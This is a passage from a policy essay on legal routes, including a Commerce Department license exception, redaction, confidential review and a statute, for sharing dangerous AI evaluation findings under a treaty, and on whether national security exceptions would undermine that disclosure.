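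The Commerce Department could create a license exception for safety findings. *License Exceptions*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines an exception as an authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a license. BIS writes these exceptions for particular purposes. License Exception ACE covers cybersecurity tools, and the contents list in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* includes an exception called Syria Peace and Prosperity. An exception for safety findings would fill a gap, because the exclusion for reporting software flaws has no equivalent for biology.

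Such an exception might have four terms:

1. It covers unpublished technology and software that a reviewer needs in order to check a finding the treaty requires.
2. The company may send this material only to reviewers whom both BIS and the treaty body have approved.
3. Reviewers may use it only to check the finding or to reduce the danger, and may not pass it on.
4. It does not cover model weights, or any transfer that the company knows will assist a weapons program or foreign military intelligence.

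The company could then send the annex to an approved virologist in Britain on the day it finished the test. Without the exception, it would have to apply for a license. The EAR allow the government up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, so the wait could use up all the time the treaty allows.

Even a well-written exception would only permit disclosure, so a company could still withhold the annex. BIS could remove a country's reviewers from the approved list during a dispute, or repeal the exception, as it repealed the control on model weights. The exception would not apply to ITAR technical data or Restricted Data. It also would not bind other countries, so a Dutch company would still need permission under Dutch law.

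Congress could go further by passing a statute that requires developers to publish summaries and give the annex to approved reviewers. The statute could also specify that a short mandatory review does not end the fundamental research exclusion, and set a deadline for the Energy Department to decide whether a model's answer is Restricted Data. A developer might challenge the duty to publish as compelled speech, but a narrow duty to report test results would be easier to defend than a duty to publish everything.

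Legislation would take much longer than a BIS rule. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the Act to carry it out about 18 months later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and companies will not have to comply until about 18 months after that. But a company planning a long research program could rely on a statute with more confidence than on a rule.

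### The four designs compared

If each design worked as intended, the virus evaluation would have these results. The times are rough estimates.

| Design | What the public learns | What other governments learn | Who decides | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security exception | The summary, if the exception does not reach it | That the United States has withheld something, if the treaty requires notice | The U.S. government | Immediate, with no fixed end to the secrecy |
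| Redaction | The summary and the reason for removing the annex | The same as the public | The company, subject to later enforcement | No delay beyond the publication deadline |
| Confidential disclosure | The summary and the body's verdict | The verdict, and the annex if the treaty lets them read it | The body, within the treaty's confidentiality rules | Weeks or months, once the body exists |
| License exception or statute | The summary | What approved reviewers may tell them | BIS or Congress sets the terms, and the company applies them | The same day, once the rule exists |

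Redaction would be the easiest to adopt because developers already know how it works, but the public would have to trust a company's account of its own model. Only confidential review and the license exception let foreign experts see the evidence. An international body would probably need the exception anyway, unless a federal agency handled every transfer. A treaty could combine the three by requiring a public summary, allowing a redacted annex, and sending the full annex to approved reviewers. It would then need a general security exception only for findings that a government would withhold even from those reviewers.

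### Whether the exceptions would defeat the treaty

The main objection to these designs is that a government could use them to hide what the treaty was meant to expose. If an American model could shut down another country's power grid, that country would want to know. The United States would have a military reason to keep the result secret, and a security exception would make the secrecy lawful. Trade law partly guards against such abuse because a country notices a new tariff on its exports and can complain, but nobody abroad would notice an unpublished test.

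Supporters of an exception reply that powerful countries would not join without one. American practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this claim. The Senate consented to the convention on condition that samples collected in the United States would not go to foreign laboratories for analysis, and section 740.11 leaves such samples out of its exception. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The United States would probably want at least as much protection for its most advanced AI models as it insisted on for chemical plants.

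Supporters can also draw some help from GATT's history. Its drafters wanted to protect "real security interests" without letting governments excuse every kind of protectionism, according to a passage tralac quotes. For decades governments seldom relied on the security exception in formal disputes, partly because each would have suffered if others had used it freely. That restraint has weakened in trade, and it would be weaker still for AI findings, since a government could withhold a result without anyone else knowing there was anything to copy.

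The reply is convincing for the annex but much less so for the summary. Other governments can learn that a model can produce virus instructions without seeing the instructions, so a treaty can allow the method to be kept secret while still requiring disclosure of the danger. Some governments would refuse to disclose even the danger for military systems, where the score itself may be valuable intelligence. The treaty would then probably have to exclude military systems, as the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence, and its members would learn nothing about those systems.

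For civilian models, a register of withheld findings would make the exception harder to abuse. Each government would record the date, the general type of danger and the reason for secrecy. Entries would expire after a year unless the government renewed them. Other members could ask why one country had withheld forty findings and another only two. A government could still leave a finding off the register, but doing so would break the treaty.
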